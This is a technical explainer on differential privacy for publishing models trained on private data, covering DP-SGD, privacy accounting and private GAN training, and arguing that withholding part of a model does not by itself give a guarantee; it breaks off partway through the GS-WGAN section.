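# Differential privacy as a standard for releasing models trained on private data, and why sharing only part of a model does not meet it

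## What differential privacy promises when a model is released

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on procedures that publish something computed from private data, such as a table of counts, synthetic records or a trained machine-learning model. A procedure meets the condition if leaving out any one person's data would barely change the probabilities of its possible results. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistical databases. The US Census Bureau, Google, Apple and Microsoft have since adopted it, and NIST, the US standards agency, finalised guidelines for evaluating claims about it in March 2025. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes it as a data holder's promise to each person in the data that taking part will not affect them, whatever other studies or sources of information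 exist.

### Why a trained model can give away its data

Training adjusts the numbers that make up a model, called its weights, to reduce its error on a set of examples, and nothing in the process separates a general pattern from a detail of one record. Some records end up memorised, which *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines as the encoding of specific training sequences in the weights, so that the model gives them very high probability. The model can then reproduce the text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering two entire books almost word for word from one commercial model, though it tested only fourteen books and does not claim a general rate. Reproduced text is weaker evidence of memorisation when the text was predictable anyway, so *Extractable Memorization From First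 Principles* (2026) sets the threshold for a valid extraction claim by measuring how readily a model produces comparable text from outside its training set.

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Researchers usually frame it as a game, as in *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026). A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a training record or a fresh one from the same population, and the attacker guesses which it is. A reconstruction attack recovers all or part of the private records from whatever the data holder released.

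If the training data came from an addiction treatment programme, revealing that a person's record was included also reveals their connection to the programme, as *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) acknowledges. An attacker can also turn a sufficiently accurate membership test into a reconstruction attack, using the general method in *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (2026). In the simplest case, the attacker tests candidate records until one passes.

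Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that releasing a model is less serious than releasing its training data, because an outsider has to attack the model to learn anything about the data. The *Critical Review* adds that knowing a person is in the training data reveals their other attributes with certainty only when the data cover a whole population, in which case everyone's membership is already obvious. These arguments concern typical harm, whereas differential privacy is a worst-case condition that does not depend on predicting which attacks will work.

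### The definition

Older safeguards restricted what was published, by removing names or releasing only totals over large groups. Dwork and Roth give a simple example of how totals fail. Suppose a medical database that includes Mr X answers two questions: how many people in it carry the sickle cell trait, and how many people other than Mr X carry it. Both answers are counts over a large group, but subtracting one from the other reveals whether Mr X carries the trait. Inspecting each answer separately would not catch this, so the safeguard has to constrain the procedure that produces the answers.

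Call that procedure the publishing mechanism, M. It is the whole randomised process from the private data to everything an observer can see, including intermediate messages. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ (datasets that differ in one unit, such as one record) and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

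Pr stands for probability, taken over M's random choices. The data are fixed, and the definition makes no assumption about where they came from. The number ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance.

Suppose ε = 1 and that, without Mr X's record, training has a 10% chance of producing a model that completes a sentence about him with his true diagnosis. With his record, the chance is at most e times 10%, about 27%, plus δ. The limit also holds in the other direction, because D and D′ can swap places. At ε = 0.1, the 10% could rise only to about 11%. At ε = 10, the multiplier is about 22,000, so there is no limit on an event that already had a 10% chance, but a one-in-a-million event still could not rise much above 2%. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats values of ε under one as strong and values below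 ten as reasonable.

The same inequality directly limits membership inference. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) restates it as a limit on an attacker's errors, under which false alarms and missed members cannot both be rare. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members, compared with 1% by blind guessing.

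δ deserves more suspicion than its size suggests. A procedure that published each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise published nothing, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 0.001 it would expose about a thousand of them. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, therefore pass on the usual advice to keep δ far below one divided by the number of records. They also point out that the Gaussian noise common in machine learning does not fail in this all-or-nothing way.

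### Whose data counts as one unit

The guarantee depends on what "differ in one unit" means, and the data holder chooses the unit. If it is a single record, such as one chat, a bank customer who typed the same account number into fifty chats gets little protection, because removing one chat leaves forty-nine. If it is everything one person contributed, the guarantee covers all fifty chats together. The unit can be larger still, such as a hospital with all its patients, but Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues report that privately fine-tuning a large language model usually requires tens of thousands of units or more, and few projects could enlist that many hospitals.

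A guarantee for a small unit extends to a larger one, but it becomes much weaker. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues describe a case where each user supplies at most 20 examples and training gives each example a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴. The guarantee for each user is then ε = 40 and δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. An ε of 40 rules out almost nothing, because e^40 is more than 10¹⁷.

Analyses also differ in how they define neighbouring datasets. Some add or remove a unit, while others replace it with a different one. For the same ε, replacement gives a guarantee roughly twice as strong. Two published values of ε are comparable only if they use the same unit and the same definition of neighbouring datasets.

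### Sensitivity and noise

The amount of noise a mechanism needs depends on sensitivity, the most that a computed quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. Adding one patient to a hospital database changes a count of patients by at most one. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the journal version of the 2006 paper, prove that adding noise from the Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked curve centred on zero) makes such a release ε-differentially private if the scale of the noise equals the sensitivity divided by ε. For a count with ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 whether the database holds a hundred patients or a million, so the noise distorts the larger count proportionally less.

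A sum of incomes is harder to release privately, because one person could add any amount. The usual remedy is to cap each person's contribution. Training a neural network poses the same problem, because a single unusual example can produce a very large gradient (the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights). DP-SGD, the standard method for private training, therefore clips each example's gradient to a maximum length before adding noise.

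A differentially private mechanism must use randomness if its output depends on the data. A deterministic procedure that depends on the data must give different results for some pair of neighbours, so an output that is certain under one dataset is impossible under the other. Ordinary training is random in its starting weights and the order of the examples, but nobody calibrates that randomness to a sensitivity. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues judged in 2023 that research on whether unmodified training provides some privacy by itself was still at an early stage.

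### Post-processing and composition

Post-processing is the rule that anything computed from a differentially private output, without using the data again, keeps the same guarantee. Dwork and colleagues prove it in a few lines. The result of a further computation lands in a given set exactly when the original output lands in the set of values that lead there, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every set of outputs. So anyone can draw unlimited synthetic samples from a generator trained with differential privacy, and no analysis of those samples weakens the guarantee. The rule provides no protection if the original output had no guarantee.

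Composition is the rule for adding up privacy loss when the same data go into several releases. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish a result with privacy loss ε, the combined privacy loss for a patient of both is at most 2ε. Under many other definitions of privacy, two releases that are harmless separately can reveal private information when combined.

Training uses the data at every step, so composition is unavoidable. Under the simple rule, a thousand steps at ε = 0.01 each add up to 10. A sharper theorem gives a total of about 1.6, with an extra δ of 0.00001, because its bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Researchers call this calculation privacy accounting.

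### What the observer may see and know

Differential privacy is a guarantee about the procedure that produces a model. Nobody can determine ε from the weights alone, because an unprotected procedure could have produced the same weights.

The guarantee also covers everything the observer sees. When the observer and the data holder exchange messages, Dwork and colleagues apply the condition to the observer's entire view, meaning every message in both directions together with the observer's own notes and random choices. In machine learning, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues list several things an observer might see, including updates from an individual user, intermediate models, the final weights and predictions. Noise added at one of these points protects that point and everything computed from it afterwards, but not what came earlier. The usual analysis of DP-SGD assumes that the observer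 sees every noisy gradient, so its guarantee covers the intermediate models even if the data holder publishes only the final weights. Adding noise only to predictions protects much less, because the data holder can give only a limited number of answers and must keep the weights private.

The guarantee holds even if an observer knows the algorithm, the value of ε and the exact distribution of the noise, as long as the random draws stay secret. It also holds if the observer knows every other record in the dataset or has outside data that nobody anticipated. Researchers identified Netflix subscribers in supposedly anonymous viewing records by matching the records against public film ratings. A differentially private release limits how much more such matching can reveal about a subscriber whose records are included than about one whose records are not.

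Differential privacy does not prevent every harmful inference about a person. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an observer knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking is associated with lung disease, and the observer concludes that Alice is at high risk. This may hurt her, but it does not count as a breach because the observer would have reached the same conclusion whether or not she was in the study. Such studies are meant to find facts about the population. A secret that appears in many people's records gets weaker protection for a similar reason, since removing one person does not remove the secret.

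Differential privacy is a condition for publishing a model, not a way to keep it secret. Strangers may download, copy and study the weights. Differential privacy does not settle whether people consented to the use of their data. The data holder also usually keeps the raw records, and the guarantee does not protect those records from a thief who breaks in.

### GANs and federated learning

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in 2014. The generator, G, takes a list of random numbers z and turns it into a synthetic sample G(z), for instance an image. The discriminator, D (no longer the dataset of the definition above), takes a sample x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the sample is real. Training alternates between them. The discriminator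 receives a batch of real samples and a batch of synthetic ones, and its weights move so as to score the real ones higher and the synthetic ones lower. Then the discriminator stays fixed while the generator's weights move so as to raise the scores of its synthetic samples. After many rounds the samples may become hard to tell from real data. In symbols, the two networks pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

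min_G max_D  E_x[log D(x)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

E_x averages over real samples and E_z over random inputs. If the generator matched the real data perfectly, the best possible discriminator would output ½ for everything, and the expression would equal −log 4, about −1.39. Real records appear only in the average of log D(x). The generator learns about them only through the discriminator's feedback, which has encouraged proposals to publish one of the networks and withhold the other.

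In federated learning, several data holders, called clients, train a model together without pooling their records. The clients may be phones or hospitals. In each round, a central server sends out the current model, each client trains it further on its own data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into the next model. The records never move, but the server receives updates computed from them, and every client receives the intermediate models. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* warns that trained models can leak whole images and snippets of text, and describes a remedy in which each client adds a little noise to its update so that the combined model has enough. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues estimate that if protecting each client separately would take noise of size 1, a hundred clients acting together need only about a tenth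 of that each. But each client's noise is then too weak to protect it alone, so the scheme also needs cryptography or secure hardware to stop the server from seeing individual updates.

In both settings the model can be shared in part. A GAN has two networks, and a federated model has layers that a client can send or withhold. Noise reduces accuracy, so a data holder may want to share some parts without it and rely on keeping the rest secret for protection. Which parts of a trained model may a data holder publish, and on what grounds?

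## How clipping, noise and accounting give a trained model its guarantee

A data holder who trains a model with DP-SGD may publish all or any part of it, because the privacy proof covers the entire training run and post-processing extends it to anything derived from the run's output. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave the method the form that most private training still uses. It limits each record's influence at every update, where the limit is easy to enforce. They rejected the more obvious plan of training as usual and then adding noise to the finished weights, because nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move a neural network's weights over thousands of updates, and noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model.

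### One training step

Before training, the data holder chooses a clipping length C, a noise multiplier σ (sigma), a typical batch size L and a number of steps T. Each step then goes like this:

1. Draw a random batch, including each of the N training examples independently with probability q = L/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than C until its length is exactly C, and leave the others alone.
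4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by L and move the weights a small distance in the direction that reduces the error.

Clipping bounds the sensitivity of the summed gradients. A gradient's length is its straight-line length, so (3, 4) has length 5, and clipping it to C = 1 scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). Adding or removing any one example then changes the sum by at most C. Without clipping, this change would have no limit, and no fixed amount of noise would be enough.

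Each example's gradient has to be clipped before the gradients are added, so that one example can change the average by at most C/L. Many engineers clip the average gradient of a batch to keep ordinary training stable, but one very large gradient can still turn the clipped average in any direction, changing it by up to 2C. Step 2 therefore keeps the gradients separate, although ordinary training software runs faster when it combines them.

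If the data holder left out the noise, an observer who knew everyone else's data in the batch could recompute their clipped gradients and subtract them from the sum to get the remaining person's gradient. The data holder must also add noise to every coordinate, including those where the gradient is zero. A language model typically keeps a row of weights for each word in its vocabulary, and a batch without a given word produces a zero gradient for that row. Software that skipped the noise there to save time would leave the row unchanged, and anyone comparing two successive models could tell whether somebody in the batch had used the word.

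Step 5 does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it uses only the noisy sum. For the same reason, a data holder can replace it with a more complex rule, such as the Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

The clipping length C does not affect ε, because the noise grows in proportion to C. It does affect the quality of the model, since a small C distorts the gradients and a large one adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Computing that median uses the private records, so a full privacy account has to include it.

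### The Gaussian mechanism

Adding Gaussian noise to a quantity of limited sensitivity is called the Gaussian mechanism. The 2006 work on differential privacy used Laplace noise, which requires a different measure of sensitivity, the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. Suppose a model has a million weights and one example's clipped gradient, of length 1, spreads evenly over them. Each coordinate changes by 0.001, so the absolute changes add up to 1,000. Laplace noise would have to be scaled to that sum, while Gaussian noise only has to be scaled to the gradient's length of 1.

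However, Gaussian noise can never satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0. Define the privacy loss of an output as the natural logarithm of its probability under D divided by its probability under D′. Laplace noise keeps this loss at most ε everywhere. With Gaussian noise, sensitivity 1 and standard deviation σ, the loss at a point x is (2x − 1)/(2σ²), which grows without limit as x increases. Outputs far out in the tail are very rare, and a positive δ allows for them. A standard rule for ε below 1 is that σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε is enough, or about 9.7 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

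None of these formulas depends on the number of weights, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions. We can therefore rotate the coordinate axes until the difference between the two sums lies along a single axis. On every other axis, the distributions under D and D′ are identical, so we only need to compare two bell curves, each with standard deviation σC, whose centres are at most C apart.

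### Rényi differential privacy

One Gaussian step satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Choosing one pair per step and adding the pairs up discards the rest of the curve, so the total comes out too high. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, proposed a condition that adds up more accurately. Let P and Q be the distributions of the output under two neighbouring datasets. For a number λ greater than 1, called the order, the Rényi divergence between them is

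D_λ(P‖Q) = 1/(λ − 1) · ln E_Q[(P(x)/Q(x))^λ],

where E_Q averages over outputs x drawn from Q. A mechanism satisfies Rényi differential privacy (RDP) with cost R at order λ if this quantity is at most R for every pair of neighbours. Raising the ratio to the power λ gives extra weight to outputs that strongly favour one dataset, and the weight increases with the order. In the limit of infinite λ only the largest ratio counts, and the condition becomes ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0.

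The proof that a DP-SGD model is safe to release uses three facts about Rényi differential privacy (RDP). One is that a single Gaussian step with sensitivity 1 and noise standard deviation σ has an RDP privacy loss of exactly λ/(2σ²) at order λ, which follows from computing the Rényi divergence between two Gaussian distributions.

Privacy losses at the same order add up over training steps. The probability of seeing one output and then another is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, so the ratio for the pair is the product of two ratios. Whatever the first output was, the average for the second step stays below that step's limit. That limit can therefore be factored out of the average for the pair, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. This holds even when the second step depends on the result of the first, as it does in training,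 which computes each gradient at the weights from the previous step.

Finally, a total cost R at order λ implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy with

ε = R + ln(1/δ)/(λ − 1).

Mironov proves this from an inequality that RDP gives for any set S of outputs: Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ (e^R · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S])^((λ−1)/λ). If the right-hand side is at most δ, then so is the probability of S under M(D), and the allowance for δ covers it. If the right-hand side is larger than δ, it is at most δ^(−1/(λ−1)) times e^R · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the logarithm of that first factor is the second term in the formula for ε. The inequality also implies that an output that is impossible without a person's record stays impossible with it, so RDP rules out the all-or-nothing failures that an (ε, δ) guarantee alone permits.

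These proofs are short enough to check by hand. *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL (Draft version)* (2026) also contains machine-checked proofs of the addition rule, the privacy bound for Gaussian noise and the conversion.

### A worked privacy budget

Suppose that every example takes part in every step, with σ = 20 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One step costs λ/800 at order λ, so a hundred steps cost λ/8. Since ln(1/δ) is about 11.5, the conversion gives

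ε = λ/8 + 11.5/(λ − 1).

This holds for every order λ, so the data holder may use whichever gives the smallest ε. At λ = 2, ε is 11.8, almost all of it from the second term, and at λ = 50 it is 6.5, almost all from the first. The smallest ε is about 2.5, at λ ≈ 10.6. With that ε, an outcome that has a 1% chance when the model is trained without someone's record has at most about a 12% chance when the record is included.

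Adding up the ordinary guarantees for each step would have given a much worse figure. Each step satisfies an ε of about 0.24, so a hundred steps would add up to an ε of about 24, with a δ a hundred times larger.

Ten thousand steps add up to 12.5λ. The best order λ is then just below 2, which gives an ε of about 36.5. Since e^36.5 is roughly 7 × 10¹⁵, the guarantee is practically empty. With the best order, ε = a + 2√(a · ln(1/δ)), where a = T/(2σ²). When a is small, the square root dominates and quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, but when a is large, ε grows almost in proportion to T. To keep ε at 2.5 over 10,000 steps, the data holder would have to raise σ from 20 to 200.

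These figures are for neighbouring datasets that differ by one added example. If one example is replaced instead, the sum can change by up to 2C, each step adds four times as much privacy loss, and the same hundred steps give an ε of about 5.3.

### What random batches contribute

In real training, each example is used in only a small fraction of the steps, and choosing those steps at random considerably reduces the privacy loss. If a record enters each batch with a probability of 1%, then 99% of the time it has no effect on the step's output. A step that would satisfy ε = 0.5 with the record certain to be in the batch satisfies about ε = 0.0065 with this sampling. The reduction is proportionally smaller when there is little noise, and a step with ε = 5 drops only to about 0.9.

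RDP measures the privacy loss of a step by comparing a bell curve centred on 0 with a mixture that is 99% the same curve and 1% a curve centred on 1. This privacy loss has no simple formula, and Abadi and colleagues computed it numerically with the moments accountant, a forerunner of RDP. For small q and moderate noise, it is roughly what it would be if the record's largest contribution had shrunk from C to qC. The privacy loss per step is then about q²λ/(2σ²), and ε over the whole run is roughly proportional to q√T/σ.

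"Deep Learning with Differential Privacy" gives an example with q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 10,000 steps, which is a hundred passes through the data. The moments accountant gives ε = 1.26, compared with 9.34 from the best general composition theorem available at the time. After four hundred passes, the figures are 2.55 and 24.22. Random sampling accounts for the difference between 1.26 and the ε of about 15 that the RDP sum would give if the data holder went through the data in a fixed order, so that each record took part in exactly a hundred steps that an observer could identify.

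To claim this reduction, the data holder must keep the batches secret and draw them in the way the analysis assumes. In federated learning, a server that chooses which clients take part in each round knows the batch, so the reduction does not protect clients from that server. Abadi and colleagues analysed independent draws but, for speed, shuffled the data and cut it into batches. Auditors have since examined this mismatch.

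Sampling also creates a trade-off in choosing the batch size L. The noise in the sum has standard deviation σC for any L, so a larger L reduces the noise in the average but raises q. Abadi and colleagues found that the best batch size in their experiments was roughly the square root of the number of training examples.

### Tighter accountants

A privacy accountant is software that calculates the total ε. A better accountant gives a smaller proven upper limit on ε for the same trained model, so the next project can reach a given ε with less noise.

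Part of the overestimate in the worked budget comes from the conversion. *DPSUR* (2023), which proposes a faster variant of DP-SGD, uses a tighter formula, ε = R + ln((λ − 1)/λ) − (ln δ + ln λ)/(λ − 1). For the hundred steps at σ = 20, this lowers ε from 2.5 to about 2.2.

Privacy loss distribution (PLD) accounting removes the rest of the slack by keeping the full distribution of the privacy loss. Losses from successive steps add, so the accountant can compute the distribution of their total, as one would for the sum of many dice, and then calculate the δ for any ε. For the worked example, PLD gives ε of about 2.0 for a hundred steps and 33 for ten thousand. With a million examples, batches of 5,000, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, RDP gives ε = 1.2 for one pass through the data and PLD gives 0.59. After a hundred passes the figures are 4.95 and 4.62, so the choice of accountant matters less for long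 runs.

A computer has to round the privacy loss distribution (PLD) to a finite grid, and careless rounding could produce an ε that is too small. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), a recent example of normal practice, uses PLD accounting from Google's open-source library, rounds pessimistically throughout, and counts any part of the tail that falls off the grid as infinite loss. It sets δ to 1/(10n) for n units, fixes the number of steps, and then searches for the smallest σ that achieves the target ε.

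Most researchers expect PLD accounting and its equivalents to beat RDP because they lose nothing in the conversion. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found that RDP can give a smaller ε for some settings when batches have a fixed size and neighbours differ by replacement. Every accountant works with a worst-case pair of distributions that stands in for all possible neighbouring datasets. A PLD accountant needs one pair that is bad enough for every value of ε at once. An RDP accountant needs a pair that is bad enough only at a single order, so it can use a milder one, which can more than make up for the loss in conversion. A data holder using fixed-size batches therefore has reason to run both calculations and report the smaller ε. Opacus, a library for PyTorch, and JAX-Privacy both include the two kinds of accountant.

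Researchers have also studied batches that are easier to produce than independent draws. Under random allocation, each user's data goes into exactly k of the t training steps, chosen at random. *Counting on Dummies* (2026) explains that the standard calculation for independent draws multiplies identical single-step comparisons together. That does not work for random allocation, because a record that appears in one step is less likely to appear in the others. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) develops a faster way to calculate the privacy loss. It also reports that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation gives a slightly better guarantee than independent draws in nearly all settings. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) describes support for another practical variant, in which the software truncates batches that are too large for the hardware.

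### Why every intermediate model is covered

The addition rule for RDP covers all the noisy sums from step 4 together. Anyone who has those sums, the starting weights and the learning rate can compute the model after every step. The data holder can therefore publish every intermediate model, or share them with federated clients during training, without increasing ε.

This proof gives a single layer of the final model the same guarantee as the full sequence of models. Some newer proofs give a lower ε if the intermediate models stay secret, but they assume conditions that neural networks do not meet, such as a convex loss (an error surface with a single valley).

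The proof by Abadi and colleagues holds even against an observer who controls every record except the one under attack. It does not cover anything the data holder computed without noise, such as unclipped gradients, lists of who was in each batch, or a log of the training error at each step. Engineers often publish that log with a model without thinking of it as private data.

### Costs outside the training loop

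The formulas so far account for one training run. A published model usually depends on the private data in other ways too, and Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues warn that DP-SGD alone is therefore sometimes not enough for a rigorous guarantee.

Tuning is the most common case. Engineers try several learning rates or batch sizes and publish the best model, and that choice depends on the private data. The simplest remedy is to count the steps of every trial. If the data holder in the worked example ran ten trials of a hundred steps each and published one model, the accounting should include all thousand steps, which gives an ε of about 8.8 instead of 2.5. If the number of trials is random and the settings come from a fixed list, the privacy loss can grow only with the logarithm of the number of trials, but that analysis fails if the engineer chooses each new setting after looking at earlier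 results. Tuning on similar public data adds nothing to ε.

Abadi and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and the privacy parameters in advance, because adjusting them according to intermediate results can invalidate the usual composition theorems.

Preparing the data can also use up part of the privacy budget. For handwritten digits, Abadi and colleagues first compressed each image from 784 numbers to 60, using the directions in which the images varied most. Those directions depend on the private images, so the researchers calculated them from a noisy matrix and counted the privacy loss from this step toward the total. They judged the step worthwhile because accuracy was about 2% lower without it. For colour photographs, they trained the early layers on a separate dataset that they treated as public, which used none of the budget. The same issue arises with a language model's tokenizer,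 a program that splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. If engineers build the vocabulary from private messages, an unusual surname that one customer typed often enough may end up in it and be released with the model.

Some network designs break the proof at step 3. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image models, rescales each example's values using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so one record affects the gradients of all the others. Clipping still limits each gradient to length C, but each of the others can change by up to 2C when that record is added or removed. In a batch of 600, the sum could change by almost 1,200 times C, while the noise is scaled for a change of C. The layer also stores running averages of the batch statistics, which become part of the published model without passing through the noisy update. Opacus does not allow training of models that contain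 such layers. Layer normalisation avoids the problem because it rescales each example using only its own values. Training objectives that compare pairs of examples cause a similar problem, since each gradient depends on two records.

The way a computer generates noise can also break the guarantee. The proofs assume noise drawn from a continuous distribution, but a computer can represent only certain numbers. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe how the textbook method of sampling Laplace noise leaves gaps between the values it can produce. The pattern of gaps depends on the true answer, and a few queries can be enough to break the guarantee. An accountant cannot detect such a fault because it uses only the settings the engineer reports: the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and δ.

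## What a GAN must do before its parts can be published

The parts of a GAN are safe to publish if noise enters the training somewhere between the private records and those parts. The records affect the generator only through the discriminator's feedback, which is a gradient for each synthetic sample showing how its pixels would have to change to raise its score. *A Unified View of Differentially Private Deep Generative Modeling* (Chen, Kerkouche and Fritz, 2023) calls the point where noise enters this path the "privacy barrier", and only what comes after it has a privacy guarantee.

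A data holder who wants to publish the discriminator therefore has to train it with differential privacy. One who will publish only the generator can train the discriminator without noise and apply differential privacy at a later step. Researchers have tried both approaches and disagreed for several years about which produces better samples.

### Noise in the discriminator's training

The oldest design trains only the discriminator with DP-SGD. Brett Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues used it on medical data in 2017, and the best-known version is DPGAN, which Liyang Xie and colleagues published in 2018. Each discriminator step is a DP-SGD step on a random batch of real samples and a batch of synthetic ones. After one or more of these steps, the generator takes an ordinary step with no clipping or noise. The generator's gradient depends only on the random inputs z, its own weights and the discriminator's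 weights, which DP-SGD already covers.

A single ε therefore covers both networks, every intermediate version of them and any number of synthetic samples. Only the discriminator's training steps count toward that ε.

*Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model* (Zhang, Ji and Wang, 2018) adds noise only to the discriminator in its system, dp-GAN, because only the discriminator touches real data and because the contest between the two networks makes their combined privacy loss hard to estimate tightly. The discriminator is also usually the smaller and simpler network. The generator never processes a real record, so it can keep batch normalisation, which would break the privacy proof if the discriminator used it.

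Some GANs complicate clipping by adding a penalty to the discriminator's loss, computed at a random blend of a real sample and a synthetic one. The blend contains private data, so the penalty's gradient has to be part of the per-example gradient before clipping. Clipping only the main loss's gradient and adding the penalty's afterwards would leave part of each record's influence unbounded.

Training of this kind is unstable, and Zhang and colleagues tried several remedies. They clipped the gradients of the biases (the constants that a layer adds to its output) separately from the others, since bias gradients are usually close to zero. They report that this almost doubled the number of training steps possible within the privacy budget. They also started from a model trained on a small amount of public data, to save the privacy budget for later steps. Private GANs still produced poor images,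 and other researchers moved the noise elsewhere.

### Votes from many discriminators

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues introduced PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles) in 2017 to train private classifiers. The data holder splits the records into many separate shares and trains one model, a teacher, on each share without noise. The teachers then vote on the label of a new example, and the data holder adds noise to the vote counts before releasing the winning label. Each record is in only one share, so it can change at most one vote.

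PATE-GAN, which Jinsung Yoon, James Jordon and Mihaela van der Schaar proposed in 2019, applies this to the discriminator. Each training round has five steps:

1. Update every teacher discriminator on its own share of the real data and on fresh synthetic samples.
2. Show the teachers a new batch of synthetic samples.
3. Count how many teachers call each sample real and how many call it synthetic, and add noise to the counts.
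4. Train a student discriminator on the same synthetic samples, with the noisy verdicts as labels.
5. Update the generator using gradients from the student.

The student is necessary because the teachers' majority vote has no useful gradient for the generator to follow. The student trains only on synthetic samples and noisy labels, so the data holder can publish both the student and the generator. The teachers must stay secret. According to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), the training rounds repeat until they have used up the ε budget.

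Suppose 1,000 teachers judge a synthetic sample and 700 call it real. Changing one training record could shift the counts from 700 and 300 to 699 and 301. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 40 to each count hides that difference and almost never changes the verdict. One moved vote changes two counts by one each, a distance of √2, so the worst-case privacy loss per verdict is λ/σ² = λ/1600 at Rényi order λ. After 10,000 verdicts, ε is about 23 with δ = 10⁻⁵. At 64 synthetic samples per round, 10,000 verdicts cover only 156 rounds.

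PATE methods usually get a lower ε from a data-dependent analysis. When the teachers agree overwhelmingly, one changed vote is very unlikely to alter the outcome, so the privacy loss is far below the worst case. But this ε is calculated from the private records, so publishing it reveals something about them unless the data holder adds noise to it too.

PATE-GAN also has trouble with images. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz (2020), in *GS-WGAN*, trained it on pictures of handwritten digits, and after a few iterations every teacher classified every synthetic sample as fake. The student then had nothing to learn from, and its gradients vanished. Training always stalled within a thousand iterations, even when they changed the size of the networks, their starting weights and the update schedule. The original PATE-GAN paper had tested small tables of data, where choosing the random inputs carefully avoids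 the problem. Auditors have also found bugs in published PATE-GAN code.

*Scalable Differentially Private Generative Student Model via PATE* (Long, Lin and colleagues, 2019) introduces G-PATE, which removes the student and has the teachers vote directly on how the generator should change its samples. For each synthetic sample, every teacher computes the gradient that would make it rate the sample as more real. The data holder projects these gradients onto a few random directions, divides each direction into bins, and has each teacher vote for the bin that contains its own value. The data holder then adds noise to the vote counts and, for each direction, sends the generator the bin with the highest noisy count, but only if that count passes a threshold.

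The projection saves privacy budget because each direction requires its own vote. G-PATE used ten directions for images of 784 pixels. Having more teachers also helps, since more votes can tolerate more noise. For ε = 1, Long and colleagues trained 4,000 teachers on 60,000 images, so each teacher had only 15 images.

G-PATE protects only the generator. Long and colleagues argue that this is an advantage, because the generator is the only part a data holder needs to publish, and the discriminators can learn from real data without noise. The data holder must then keep all the discriminators private.

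### Noise on the gradient that reaches the generator

GS-WGAN, the method of Chen, Orekondy and Fritz, also protects only the generator, but without votes or bins. It starts from the chain rule of calculus, which splits the generator's gradient for a synthetic sample into two factors:

∇_θ L = ∇_G(z) L · J_θ G(z).

Here θ stands for the generator's weights and L for its loss. The first factor describes how the loss changes with the pixels of G(z). It comes from the discriminator, so it can carry private information. The second factor, the Jacobian, describes how the pixels change with the generator's weights. It depends only on z and θ, so it needs no noise. GS-WGAN clips the first factor, adds Gaussian noise to it, and then multiplies it by the second. The generator's update is then differentially private by post-processing.

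The split greatly reduces the noise. For a 28-by-28 image, the first factor has 784 coordinates, and with the paper's default noise, σ = 1.07, the noise vector is about 30 times as long as the clipped gradient. The gradient for the generator's weights may have millions of coordinates. With two million, the noise vector would be about 1,500 times as long as the clipped gradient. A signal 30 times weaker than the noise can still guide training, because the noise partly averages out over a batch and over many steps.

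#### Why the clipping length is 1

In an ordinary GAN, gradient lengths vary widely. Chen, Orekondy and Fritz measured an average of about 12 with a standard deviation of 10, so clipping at a length near 1 would discard most of the information about length. They therefore based the loss on the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how far one would have to move the synthetic distribution to turn it into the real one.

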